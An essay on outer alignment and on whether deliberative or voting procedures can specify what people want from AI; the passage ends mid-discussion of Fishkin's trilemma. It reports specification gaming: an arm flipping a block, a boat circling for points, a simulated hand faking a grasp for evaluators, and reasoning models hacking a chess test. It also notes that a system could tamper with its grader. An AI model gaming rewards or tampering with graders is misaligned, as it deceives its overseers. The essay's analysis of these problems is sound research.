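# Outer alignment and the use of consensus procedures to specify what people want from AI

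## What outer alignment is and why what people want is hard to specify

Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want from it. The objective is whatever training rewards, as defined by a formula, a score from another trained model, or a written set of rules that a grader applies to outputs. During training, the system produces outputs, the objective scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers' intentions affect this process only through the scores.

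Choosing the objective is hard partly because people often cannot state what they want, and because they disagree with one another. Some researchers and AI companies have therefore turned to consensus procedures, in which they have people deliberate or vote and incorporate the result into the objective. Sometimes they also use a language model to draft statements that the participants could jointly accept. Consensus here means acceptance by a large share of every main group in a population, rather than unanimity.

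Inner alignment is a separate problem. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* describes it as a possible gap between the trained model and the objective that developers used to train it. A common example is natural selection, which favored reproduction but produced humans who use contraception. A developer could in principle specify a perfect objective and still end up with a system that pursues something else.

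### The formal definition

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with a person H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition concerns A's motive, so if A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A counts as aligned even if H prefers oranges. Better knowledge of H would fix the mistake.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea to objectives in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). An objective *r* is outer aligned if every model in Opt(*r*) is trying to do what people want, where Opt(*r*) is the set of models that perform optimally on *r* with perfect training and unlimited data.

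The word "every" makes this definition demanding, because an objective fails if one optimal model does the job properly but another reaches the same score by a trick. Hubinger uses "perfect training and unlimited data" to mean that a model has the lowest possible loss (the penalty that training drives down) on every data point it ever meets, so a bad result can't be blamed on a small dataset or a weak algorithm. His example of an objective that fails is maximising the number of paperclips, which more data about paperclips would not fix.

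Outer alignment does not make a system safe by itself. In Hubinger's scheme, the model must also keep serving the training objective in situations unlike those of training, and it must be competent enough not to cause harm by mistake. Together these conditions would be enough for good behaviour, but a system might behave well without meeting all of them. One reviewer of the post found its definitions confusing and asked for some mathematics, partly because they rely on inferring an agent's objective perfectly from its behaviour, which nobody has defined exactly. For most purposes people use the looser test in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which is whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimise the objective.

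Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, thinks dividing alignment into inner and outer problems misleads people. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises the plan he criticises as capturing what we want very precisely in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimising it. Turner argues that each step contains a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. This is a good argument against holding out for a perfect objective, but a weaker one against the everyday problem of choosing what to reward, because developers have to reward something and some choices are plainly worse than others.

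### How an objective goes wrong

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases in which a system satisfied the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers intended. One simple case comes from a 2017 experiment with a robotic arm.

The designers wanted the arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. What they wrote down as the reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching it. For the scene they had in mind this works, since a red block resting on a blue block has its bottom face well off the table. But so does a red block lying upside down. Picking up a block and placing it accurately is difficult, flipping it over is easy, and the agent flipped it over and collected the reward. (Taken literally, the formula would have paid best for a red block balanced upside down on the blue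 one, which nobody wanted either.)

The fix seems obvious in hindsight. The reward should also require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block. The task involved only two blocks, yet Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

The height of the bottom face was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a starker example of a proxy failing to match its purpose. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and gave the agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Judged by score alone, the training was a success, since the agent averaged 20 percent higher than human players, according to OpenAI's *Faulty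 reward functions* (2016). The article attributes the problem to a general habit of relying on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general pattern that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure when someone optimises it hard enough. This happens partly through selection. The proxy score of any output can be treated as its true value plus an error. Among a handful of ordinary outputs, the errors may be small, and the best-scoring output is probably good. But a search through millions of outputs for the highest score favours large errors just as much as high value. Researchers have since measured how far and how fast this happens with learned rewards.

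Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, bases a definition on the same idea. A proxy can look reasonable within a familiar range of behaviour, and reward hacking happens when pursuing it makes the system do worse on the true objective outside that range. He proposes balancing pursuit of the proxy against staying close to the familiar behaviour. This limits the damage from a bad objective but does not improve the objective.

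An objective can therefore be good enough for a weak system but not for a strong one. Krakovna and colleagues expected slight errors in a specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed. They also note that the same ingenuity produced AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and that there is no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports a result consistent with their prediction, from an experiment in which language models were told to win against a chess engine. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often hacked the test without being prompted to, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. This evidence is limited, because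 it covers only four models and they differed in more than strength.

### How language models get their objectives

No one can write a formula for a good answer to a request for advice, but recognising one is much easier. Nathan Lambert opens *Lecture 8* by showing two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asking which is better. He uses them to raise the question of whether people find it easier to write a good example or to choose between a good one and a bad one. Most readers can pick one of the poems, but few could write down what made it better.

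Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. Turning many people's choices into a single score requires some mathematical assumptions. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. At this last stage, the objective is the reward model's score, and people give feedback only occasionally or not at all.

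The objective is therefore two steps removed from what people want. The reward model approximates the choices people made, and those choices approximate what they would have wanted had they seen everything relevant. Either approximation can fail. In a 2017 experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, human evaluators watched a simulated hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. This could happen even if the reward model predicted the evaluators' choices correctly, because the evaluators approved of what looked like a grasp.

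The other usual way to supply an objective is a rule document, of which Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known examples. It states in ordinary language how a model should behave, including which requests to refuse, what to do when instructions conflict, and how frank to be. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers using a written principle, and its judgments replace many of the human comparisons. Developers can read, debate and amend a rule document, which they can hardly do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model, and the public can comment on it. But a grader has to apply the rules to score answers, so training rewards answers that fit the grader's interpretation of them.

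*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which a reward didn't match the written description of what the company wanted. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality, and its prompt asked for a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor who would use playful language to puncture pretension. To train the personality, OpenAI used a reward signal meant to encourage that style, but the signal favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, which the prompt hadn't asked for. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, answers that mentioned these creatures scored higher than answers to the same problem that didn't.

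The model learned from this reward, and the Nerdy personality produced 66.7 percent of ChatGPT's goblin mentions but only 2.5 percent of its responses. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblins. This did little harm, but the designers knew what they wanted, had described it in plain English, and still rewarded something slightly different for months without noticing. The spread to other settings is, strictly speaking, a matter of how training generalises, and a better reward might not have contained it.

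### What one person wants

In the cases so far, the designers knew what they wanted and only the reward was wrong, but often what people want is itself unclear. Christiano defines alignment as an AI trying to do what its operator, H, wants. He adds that "what H wants" is an even more problematic phrase than "trying", and that clarifying it in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour is part of the alignment problem. This is slightly at odds with the rest of his essay, which sets aside the question of which thing is right. He answers that an aligned system would help to clarify H's preferences by asking when the matter is important enough and not asking when the question would only annoy, but this assumes that H has an answer.

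A person's actions may not show what she wants. Suppose a woman smokes, says that she wants to stop, and buys a packet every morning. Her purchases fit the explanation that she prefers smoking and says otherwise out of politeness, but they also fit the explanation that she wants to stop and keeps failing. *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* argues that any behaviour is compatible with perfect rationality if the person is assumed to have complicated enough desires. An AI system therefore cannot tell from observation alone whether an action reflects what she wants or a failure to act on it, so someone has to supply that assumption. The essay argues that if the assumption is wrong, a system that predicts her actions better will treat her worse.

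Asking her is better than watching her, but her answers depend on what she has had time to think about. She may give one answer today, another after reading the evidence, and a third after talking to a friend who has stopped. It is unclear which of these answers the objective should capture. An AI system can also change her preferences. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is rewarded for satisfying users. It can earn that reward either by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

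Much current practice avoids these difficulties by treating preferences as a substitute for values. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, borrows the philosophical term "preferentist" for such methods and shows how the substitution works. Fairness, for instance, becomes a preference that a model avoid offensive stereotypes of marginalised groups, which raters can judge. But a person who cares about fairness may care more about who gets a loan, and she can express that only if someone shows her a loan application.

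The one-person gap is the difference between what someone says or does now and what she wants, or would want on reflection. It would exist even if there were only one person.

### What many people want

The many-person gap would remain even if everyone knew exactly what they wanted. Two sincere, well-informed people might think for years about whether a chatbot should explain to a terminally ill adult how assisted dying works, and one might conclude that it should answer fully while the other concludes that it should decline. The system still has to do something. Further reflection may bring the two people closer or sharpen their disagreement.

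Giving the system an ethical theory does not solve this problem. The essay *Don't call it AI alignment* observes that philosophers disagree deeply about which theory is right, and that even among those who accept the one its author considers most plausible, a substantial fraction would not want an AI aligned exclusively to it. "Human values" are just as contested a target. Another common definition of alignment refers to the designer's intent, which settles whose wishes count by leaving the question to whoever builds the system.

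Hubinger's formal definition does not specify whose judgment counts when people disagree. It refers to actions that "we" would judge to be bad, which works for paperclips because everyone would object to a world full of them. But people disagree about assisted dying, so an objective can be outer aligned with one half of a population and misaligned with the other half. Ordinary RLHF hides this disagreement because it trains one reward model on all the raters' comparisons, and that model outputs a single score.

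The two gaps need different treatment. Information, time and discussion might help a person find out what she wants, but they do not by themselves settle what to do when two people want incompatible things. Somebody has to choose a rule for that. The gaps are easy to confuse because a 60–40 split in a survey looks the same whether people have a settled disagreement or have never considered the question.

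### Have language models already solved the problem?

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that one large part of the difficulty had turned out to be smaller than expected. He addressed his argument to MIRI, whose best-known writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had long warned that alignment would be extremely hard. In a parable Yudkowsky used to illustrate the worry, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and a device that granted the wish literally could throw her out of the building. He also wanted her alive, unburned and healthy, but had not thought to say so. The list of such things is too long for anyone to write into a formula.

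Barnett distinguishes two tasks. The first is to produce an explicit function that rates how good or bad an outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. The second is to get an AI system to care about that function. He argues from talks and papers of 2016 and 2017 that MIRI's writers had treated both as hard. Soares, for example, described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because its master told it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. By contrast, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that the first task was well on the way to a solution, because developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate function.

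Barnett claimed that GPT-4 made its judgements available in words that people could check and use. This takes more than understanding human values, because a system that understands them might still lie about them or stay silent. Many readers took him to mean that MIRI had thought AI would never understand human values, and replied that MIRI had never thought so, but he had already rejected that reading. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he claimed no progress on the second task.

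An online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies that training on human text makes human concepts more salient to a model, but that this does not help much. A model has to learn about the word "kindness" to predict the next word in a text, but that does not mean kindness will guide its behavior. This may be true, but it concerns the second task, inner alignment, which Barnett had already conceded was an open problem.

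Another reply is that training does not reward a model's knowledge of human values. If developers do as Barnett suggests and reward a new system whenever an existing model approves of its outputs, the objective is that model's approval. For ordinary outputs, approval and goodness mostly coincide, but a powerful system that searches for whatever earns approval will also find the cases where they differ, as the simulated hand found the spot in front of the camera. A capable enough system could also tamper with the grader, since the grader is a physical thing in the same world. Barnett's evidence comes from asking a model questions, so we can learn little from it about what happens when another system optimises hard against the answers.

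Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who take his side, respond in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution could act on human brains only through the genome, which holds comparatively little information, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They say a better comparison is a child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest and predictably comes to condemn it too. "You do get what you train for", they write, and when the result disappoints, developers can see the problem and correct it in the next version, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The three co-founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

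But if it is right, the choice of objective matters more, because a process that reliably instils whatever the reward favours will also instil the reward's mistakes. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to act as a nerdy mentor, the reward favoured mentions of goblins, and the model learned to mention them. GPT-5.1 could presumably have explained, if asked, that a nerdy mentor need not mention goblins, but its understanding of the instruction did not correct the reward.

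Barnett does seem to be right that nobody has to write human values out by hand, and that the broom's literal-mindedness poorly describes current language models. His essay does not settle the empirical question of how well a model's verdicts hold up as a target for much stronger systems. His standard, a function that matches the judgements of ordinary humans, also assumes that those judgements agree. People agree about whether to throw someone's mother out of a building, but they give opposite answers on assisted dying, so a model that matches some of them contradicts others.

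## Deciding what a consensus procedure can contribute

People disagree about assisted dying, so somebody has to decide how a model responds when a terminally ill adult asks about it. The simplest arrangement is for the developer to decide. Its staff can write a rule, add it to the rule document and start training on it the same week. A consensus procedure is slower and costs more, because someone has to gather a group of people, give them information and time to talk, and combine their judgements into a single result. It is worth using only if it contributes something that a thoughtful employee could not.

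Supporters of consensus procedures claim that they find out what people want, treat people fairly when they disagree, and give the result authority. A procedure can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a secret survey of a million people might reveal a great deal about what they want, but nobody would be obliged to defer to the result.

### Finding out what people want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but does not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

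In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond, which is in box B. The argument for deliberation generalises from this example. What people ask for depends on their beliefs, some of which are false or incomplete, and an AI system should serve the wishes they would have if someone corrected those beliefs. Information and discussion correct some of them, so an objective built on the answers people give after deliberation will match what they want better than one built on their first answers. Suppose a man says that a chatbot should refuse to discuss assisted dying because he believes the practice is illegal in his country. If he learns that it is legal, he may change his mind, and a survey taken a day earlier would have recorded the answer based on his mistake.

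In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect input from diverse people to be more accurate on factual questions, partly because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, calls the same target informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and informed. He agrees that using it would avoid many errors, but points out that it requires applying a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. In a deliberation, the filter consists of the briefing papers, the choice of expert speakers and how the facilitator runs the discussion, and whoever controls these has some control over the answer.

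### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky took the argument about Fred to its limit by proposing that the first superintelligence carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he describes as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would start from detailed knowledge of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain. It would work out what each person would come to want, taking into account how people influence one another, and act where the results agreed.

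Extrapolation can overrule a decision as well as a mistaken guess. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at the plan if he were less hateful. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

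Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" names three quantities that make an extrapolation of your wishes less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

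Coherence means strong agreement among many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Unlike a majority vote, it takes the strength of preferences into account, so a firm, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Steering humanity into a specific future requires much more agreement than ruling one out. Yudkowsky's example is a future humanity that will probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where people's volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

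Nobody can build Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and he called writing it as an ordinary program "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Actual consensus procedures instead have living people read, listen and argue for hours or days. They can therefore discover wishes a short distance from what people want now, and perhaps a few at a medium distance. Their advantage is that participants can object to what others conclude on their behalf. Yudkowsky thinks this matters a good deal between humans. He argues that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. Replacing the participants with language models that simulate deliberating citizens removes this safeguard.

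His asymmetry between steering and forbidding is harder to apply to a chatbot. It would suggest requiring more agreement before a model promotes something than before it refuses something. But a refusal leaves the patient who asked about assisted dying without an answer, and people who favour answering could fairly complain if a small minority were enough to block it.

### Errors that deliberation adds

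The case for deliberation assumes that talking and thinking remove more mistakes than they introduce. Many writers on alignment find this assumption attractive because it seems to avoid the unsettled philosophical question of what a person's "actual preferences" are. They can propose to let the person think for a long time under good conditions and treat her conclusion as the answer. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about alignment for many years, doubts that this works reliably.

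Dai explains his doubts in an exchange with Paul Christiano beneath Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. The essay argues that people should have the time and safety to decide what they want without competition distorting the result, for example by letting aligned AI systems compete for them. Dai replies that competition may be what has kept human deliberation on course. Today's standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment, and he thinks they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to keep up in living standards. Without such pressure, standards might drift. People hold beliefs partly to signal something to others, so he expects fashions in belief to wander much as fashions in clothing do. New technology can also disrupt good habits unintentionally, and he cites cable news and social media as examples.

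Dai thinks failed deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses a loss of about 10 percent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent from "hard" ones. He sees little evidence for the permanent backsliding that Dai fears, and he worries more that people will use AI to lock in a bad view before they've had time to abandon it. Even so, he considers the whole problem about as important as AI alignment.

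Both estimates are guesses about the very long run, so they are little help in judging how often a weekend assembly goes wrong. There is some reason for concern at that scale too. Summarizing a 2021 article by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, PoliSciData reports that deliberation among strongly opinionated people can produce irrational group preferences, although deliberation tends to help when participants are willing to express indifference. Christiano also observes that talking to other people is a critical part of deliberation but creates opportunities for manipulation.

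Defenders of deliberation can fairly reply that first impressions contain errors too, and that a person who distrusts a line of reasoning can weigh it against her gut feeling. But we still don't know how large either kind of error is. Organisers can at least record what participants thought before and after deliberating, find out what changed their minds, and reopen the question later. If Christiano is right about lock-in, reopening the question matters most.

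### Choosing fairly between conflicting wants

When well-informed people still disagree, as they may about assisted dying, the case for a consensus procedure has to rest on fairness.

The main premise comes from Gabriel, who argues that people hold a variety of reasonable and contrasting beliefs about value, so the task is to find a way of selecting principles that respects this fact, rather than to identify the true moral theory and install it in machines. Two further premises are that one default has to serve people who disagree, and that building a system does not make the builder's values better than anyone else's. Together, these premises suggest that the default should come from a procedure that gives weight to the views of everyone it affects. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on combining human feedback, takes a similar position, describing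 alignment as establishing fair principles for incorporating the diversity of values that people hold.

The argument needs a fair rule for combining judgements, but several reasonable rules can produce different results from the same judgements. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and three rules each choose a different winner. The Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, chooses C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time, chooses B. Impossibility theorems show that no rule has every property one might want, so requiring fairness excludes some rules but doesn't determine which of the rest to use.

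Having to choose an aggregation rule is less of a problem for the argument than it seems, because a developer who doesn't choose one deliberately still uses one. Conitzer and colleagues point out that standard RLHF already combines different raters' judgements, in a way that is either opaque or flawed. A deliberate choice at least gives people something to criticise.

It is also unclear who should count. Gabriel asks whether the interests of future people and of animals should matter. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that others may have to represent animals and small children, whose preferences are hard to collect. Someone must decide whom to include before the procedure starts, so this question cannot be left to the procedure.

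### Giving the choice authority

A developer could in principle reach a fair result alone, by studying public opinion, weighing every group's views properly and writing the same rule that a good assembly would have written. Some people would still object that nobody gave the developer the right to decide.

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, build an argument on this objection. Their premise is that humanity should keep and expand its ability to choose its own future. They define a system's alignment target as the range of futures it aims to create. Choosing one target for every powerful system, or for a single all-powerful one, therefore amounts to choosing humanity's future, so humanity must choose the target. They call the proper target the will of humanity, meaning every person's final, deliberate judgements across all possible futures.

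The argument is strongest for the systems that Konya and colleagues have in mind. It is weaker for a chatbot's policy on assisted dying, which does not determine the future of the species and which users in a competitive market can avoid by switching to another chatbot. Konya and colleagues allow for this by saying that a system that affects only some people should answer to those people. This narrower version of the argument covers a chatbot used by a national health service, whose patients may have no alternative. The stronger version also becomes harder to dismiss as a few models come to mediate more of what people read and decide.

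Whether a procedure has authority is a separate question from whether people accept its results. Conitzer and colleagues list broader buy-in as an advantage of their approach, and a developer can measure buy-in with a survey. But people sometimes accept rules that nobody had the right to make and reject the results of fair votes. Authority depends on the procedure itself, including who could take part and whether the developer had to act on the result. If a developer consults a thousand people and then adopts the recommendations it already liked, the developer has still made the decision.

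### Agreement is not correctness

Large majorities have agreed on terrible things, and an AI system trained on the consensus of 1800 would have learned some of them. Dale and Saad add, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, that evolution may have shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to doubt them. If people favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce, the fact that nearly everyone does it is no evidence that it is right. A consensus procedure is poorly suited to detecting this problem because it selects values that nearly everyone shares.

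Gabriel answers that an AI system has to align with somebody's beliefs about value, because nobody can give it value itself. A developer's beliefs have the same evolutionary history as everyone else's, so letting the developer decide does not remove the problem. This reply works well when consensus is defended on grounds of fairness or authority, since neither defense requires the result to be true. It does not help anyone who offers consensus as proof that a rule is morally right.

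Limiting what a procedure can approve offers some protection. In Gabriel's example, a society could avert violence by punishing an innocent scapegoat, which might serve the collective interest and still be wrong. A developer could tell participants in advance that some rights are not up for a vote, though it would have to justify its list. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral outlooks share influence over a decision. This would keep a popular mistake from fully determining the decision, as long as at least one of the outlooks does not include it.

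### Preferences may be the wrong thing to collect

Ignorance, addiction and shortsightedness lead people to want things that harm them. People also have preferences about how others live (Gabriel mentions beliefs about other people's sexuality), and some want others to suffer. A procedure that adds up preferences will include all of these, so a majority could vote for a chatbot that refuses to give gay teenagers advice about dating.

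Gabriel takes another problem from the economist Amartya Sen, which is that preferences adapt to circumstances. A person who has had a hard life may ask for little because she has learned to expect little. A procedure that gives her exactly what she asks for makes her deprivation part of the objective. Better information may not help, since she can know all the facts and still believe that she deserves no more. Information does not remove cruelty either, and Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harmful ones.

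The best reply is that organisers can ask participants which rule a model should follow for everyone, rather than what they prefer, and can require them to give reasons to people who would live under it. Participants would then find it awkward to offer "I don't like those people" as a reason, and others could challenge it. This brings the result closer to the alignment with principles that Gabriel recommends. A principle can give users freedom within limits. John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. But changing the question does little about adaptive preferences. Someone who expects little from life will probably propose modest rules too, and may defer to more confident speakers.

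### Some disagreements last

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers argues that seeking consensus misunderstands what politics is for. She relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If he was right, listening will not resolve these conflicts, and the job of democratic institutions is to manage them openly. The losers of a vote keep their rights, go into opposition and try again. She argues that those who build an algorithm to find agreement have already decided that agreement is the goal, and that the losing side has no standing under it.

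Her example of a better use of AI comes from Japan's 2026 lower house election. A new party, Team Mirai, used a chatbot to explain its proposals to voters, which received more than 38,000 questions and over 6,000 suggestions. Other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but the exchanges helped reveal that a significant minority had doubts, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. Team Mirai chose to represent that minority and won 11 seats with almost 7 percent of the vote. The chatbot helped the party find a disagreement, and the party then had to defend its position in the election.

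Developers can't avoid having a policy by leaving a question open, because whatever the model does when the patient asks her question is a policy. But a procedure can show that people disagree without making up a compromise. Conitzer and colleagues mention voting rules that select several answers, which a model could present side by side, and they note that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may itself be unfair. CEV similarly leaves options open where people's wishes diverge.

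Wichers calls the problem categorical, meaning that no better objective could solve it, which seems too strong. Her criticism is a strong objection to a procedure that must produce one agreed statement on every question, but a much weaker one to a procedure that can return "no agreement", publishes the minority's reasons and sets a date for reconsidering. She is right that publishing an algorithm's code does not let people contest the choices inside it, and the same is true of publishing a rule document that the public cannot change.

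### What no procedure can do

Even a unanimous, well-informed and perfectly fair result only describes what people want, and training needs a score. The robotic arm's designers agreed completely about the goal, but the arm still flipped the Lego block upside down. A panel of citizens could have unanimously endorsed OpenAI's description of a playful, nerdy mentor, and the reward would still have favoured goblins. Having more people help write a rule may reveal more of its missing conditions, but they cannot foresee everything that a strong optimiser will find.

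Agreement about an objective does not make a trained system adopt it, so the problem of inner alignment remains. Yudkowsky wrote of his own proposal that, without a technical solution, it does not matter what the designer of a superintelligence wants, and that debating the goal before finding one is premature. He thought that choosing something good for the AI to do was a moderately difficult theoretical problem, and that the hard part was designing a goal system that keeps a chosen target without wiping out humanity.

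He also said that a project can fail just as easily at the last step as at the first, so the choice of goal still matters. It matters sooner than he expected, because developers already train models on written rules that affect millions of conversations. They cannot wait for a complete theory of alignment before deciding what those rules should be.

### Which questions to put to people

The Harm Principle gives a rough way to sort questions about a model's behaviour. If the consequences fall mainly on the user, she can usually choose for herself. If they fall on people outside the conversation, those people need a common default to protect them, and a consensus procedure is a reasonable way to set it. Questions of fact should go to people who know the subject. Voting can settle some factual questions well, but the usual argument for it holds only if voters are right more often than chance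 and make different mistakes. This is unlikely on a technical matter few of them have studied.

| Question | Who should settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How blunt or formal should answers be? | The user | She is the one who has to read them. |
| Should the model help to find a stranger's home from a photograph? | The public, through a common default | The stranger bears the risk and has no say in the conversation. |
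| Would these laboratory instructions help someone to make a dangerous pathogen? | Experts | The answer depends on biology. |
| How much of that risk is acceptable for the sake of legitimate research? | The public, after experts report | Everyone shares the risk, and weighing it is a value judgement. |

Many questions have to be split up before anyone can decide who should answer each part. On assisted dying, lawyers can say what the law permits, and clinicians can say what is known about how information on the subject affects people in distress. Users could control a setting for whether the model raises the subject unprompted or waits to be asked. A consensus procedure is suitable for deciding how the model should treat an adult who asks directly and has chosen no setting, and how much weight to give to the chance that the person asking is not a terminally ill adult. If the participants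 cannot agree, the developer still needs a default and should say openly that it chose the default itself.

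## Choosing the participants and running the deliberation

A developer may want the public to decide how a model should treat an adult who asks about assisted dying, but it cannot hold a discussion with the whole public. Organisers therefore convene a mini-public, a small group usually picked by lottery to resemble the population, to deliberate on everyone's behalf. Its answer is useful only if the rest of the population would have reached a similar one after the same discussion. That depends on who takes part and how the organisers run the discussion.

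### Recruiting a mini-public

Recruitment usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample of people, often by post, and ask anyone interested for a few facts such as age, sex, region and education. They then hold a stratified lottery, which draws volunteers from each category in proportion to its share of the population. If 35 percent of adults have a degree but 60 percent of the volunteers do, an ordinary lottery for 100 seats would give graduates about 60, while a stratified one would give them 35. Organisers often pay participants and cover their travel so that people who couldn't otherwise afford to give up a weekend can take part.

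The lottery corrects only for what the organisers asked about. All 100 participants still answered a letter from a stranger and agreed to spend days talking about policy, and they may differ from people who ignored it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that groups with more time, or more knowledge of the process, can dominate such exercises. Paying participants helps those who are short of time but does little for those who lack interest or trust. If people who distrust AI companies throw the invitation away, a panel can match the census on age and region and still trust those companies more than the population does. Organisers could reduce this bias by asking volunteers how they feel about AI and stratifying on the answers, if a good survey shows how the whole population feels.

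Small groups also miss minority views by chance. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe formats that range from consensus conferences of about 14 people to a citizens' assembly of about 160 in British Columbia and deliberative polls of several hundred. A random group of 14 has about a 23 percent chance of missing a view held by one person in ten. A random group of 160 will almost certainly include someone with that view, but it has a 20 percent chance of missing a view held by one person in a hundred.

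Organisers first have to decide who is eligible to be invited. America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll that Fishkin and colleagues ran, drew its participants from registered voters. It therefore included no undocumented immigrants, although one of its questions was whether they should have to leave the country before applying to live there legally. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and spoke about them, which helped a little. The problem is harder for a chatbot because its users live in many countries and nobody has a list of the people it affects. A developer that recruits in only one country learns only what people there would accept.

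### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, argues that three democratic goals conflict: political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), participation (as many people as possible take part), and deliberation (they consider the issue thoughtfully). A format can usually achieve two of these at the expense of the third.

A national referendum secures equality and participation because every adult can vote and every vote has the same weight. But each voter has one vote among millions and therefore little reason to study the question.

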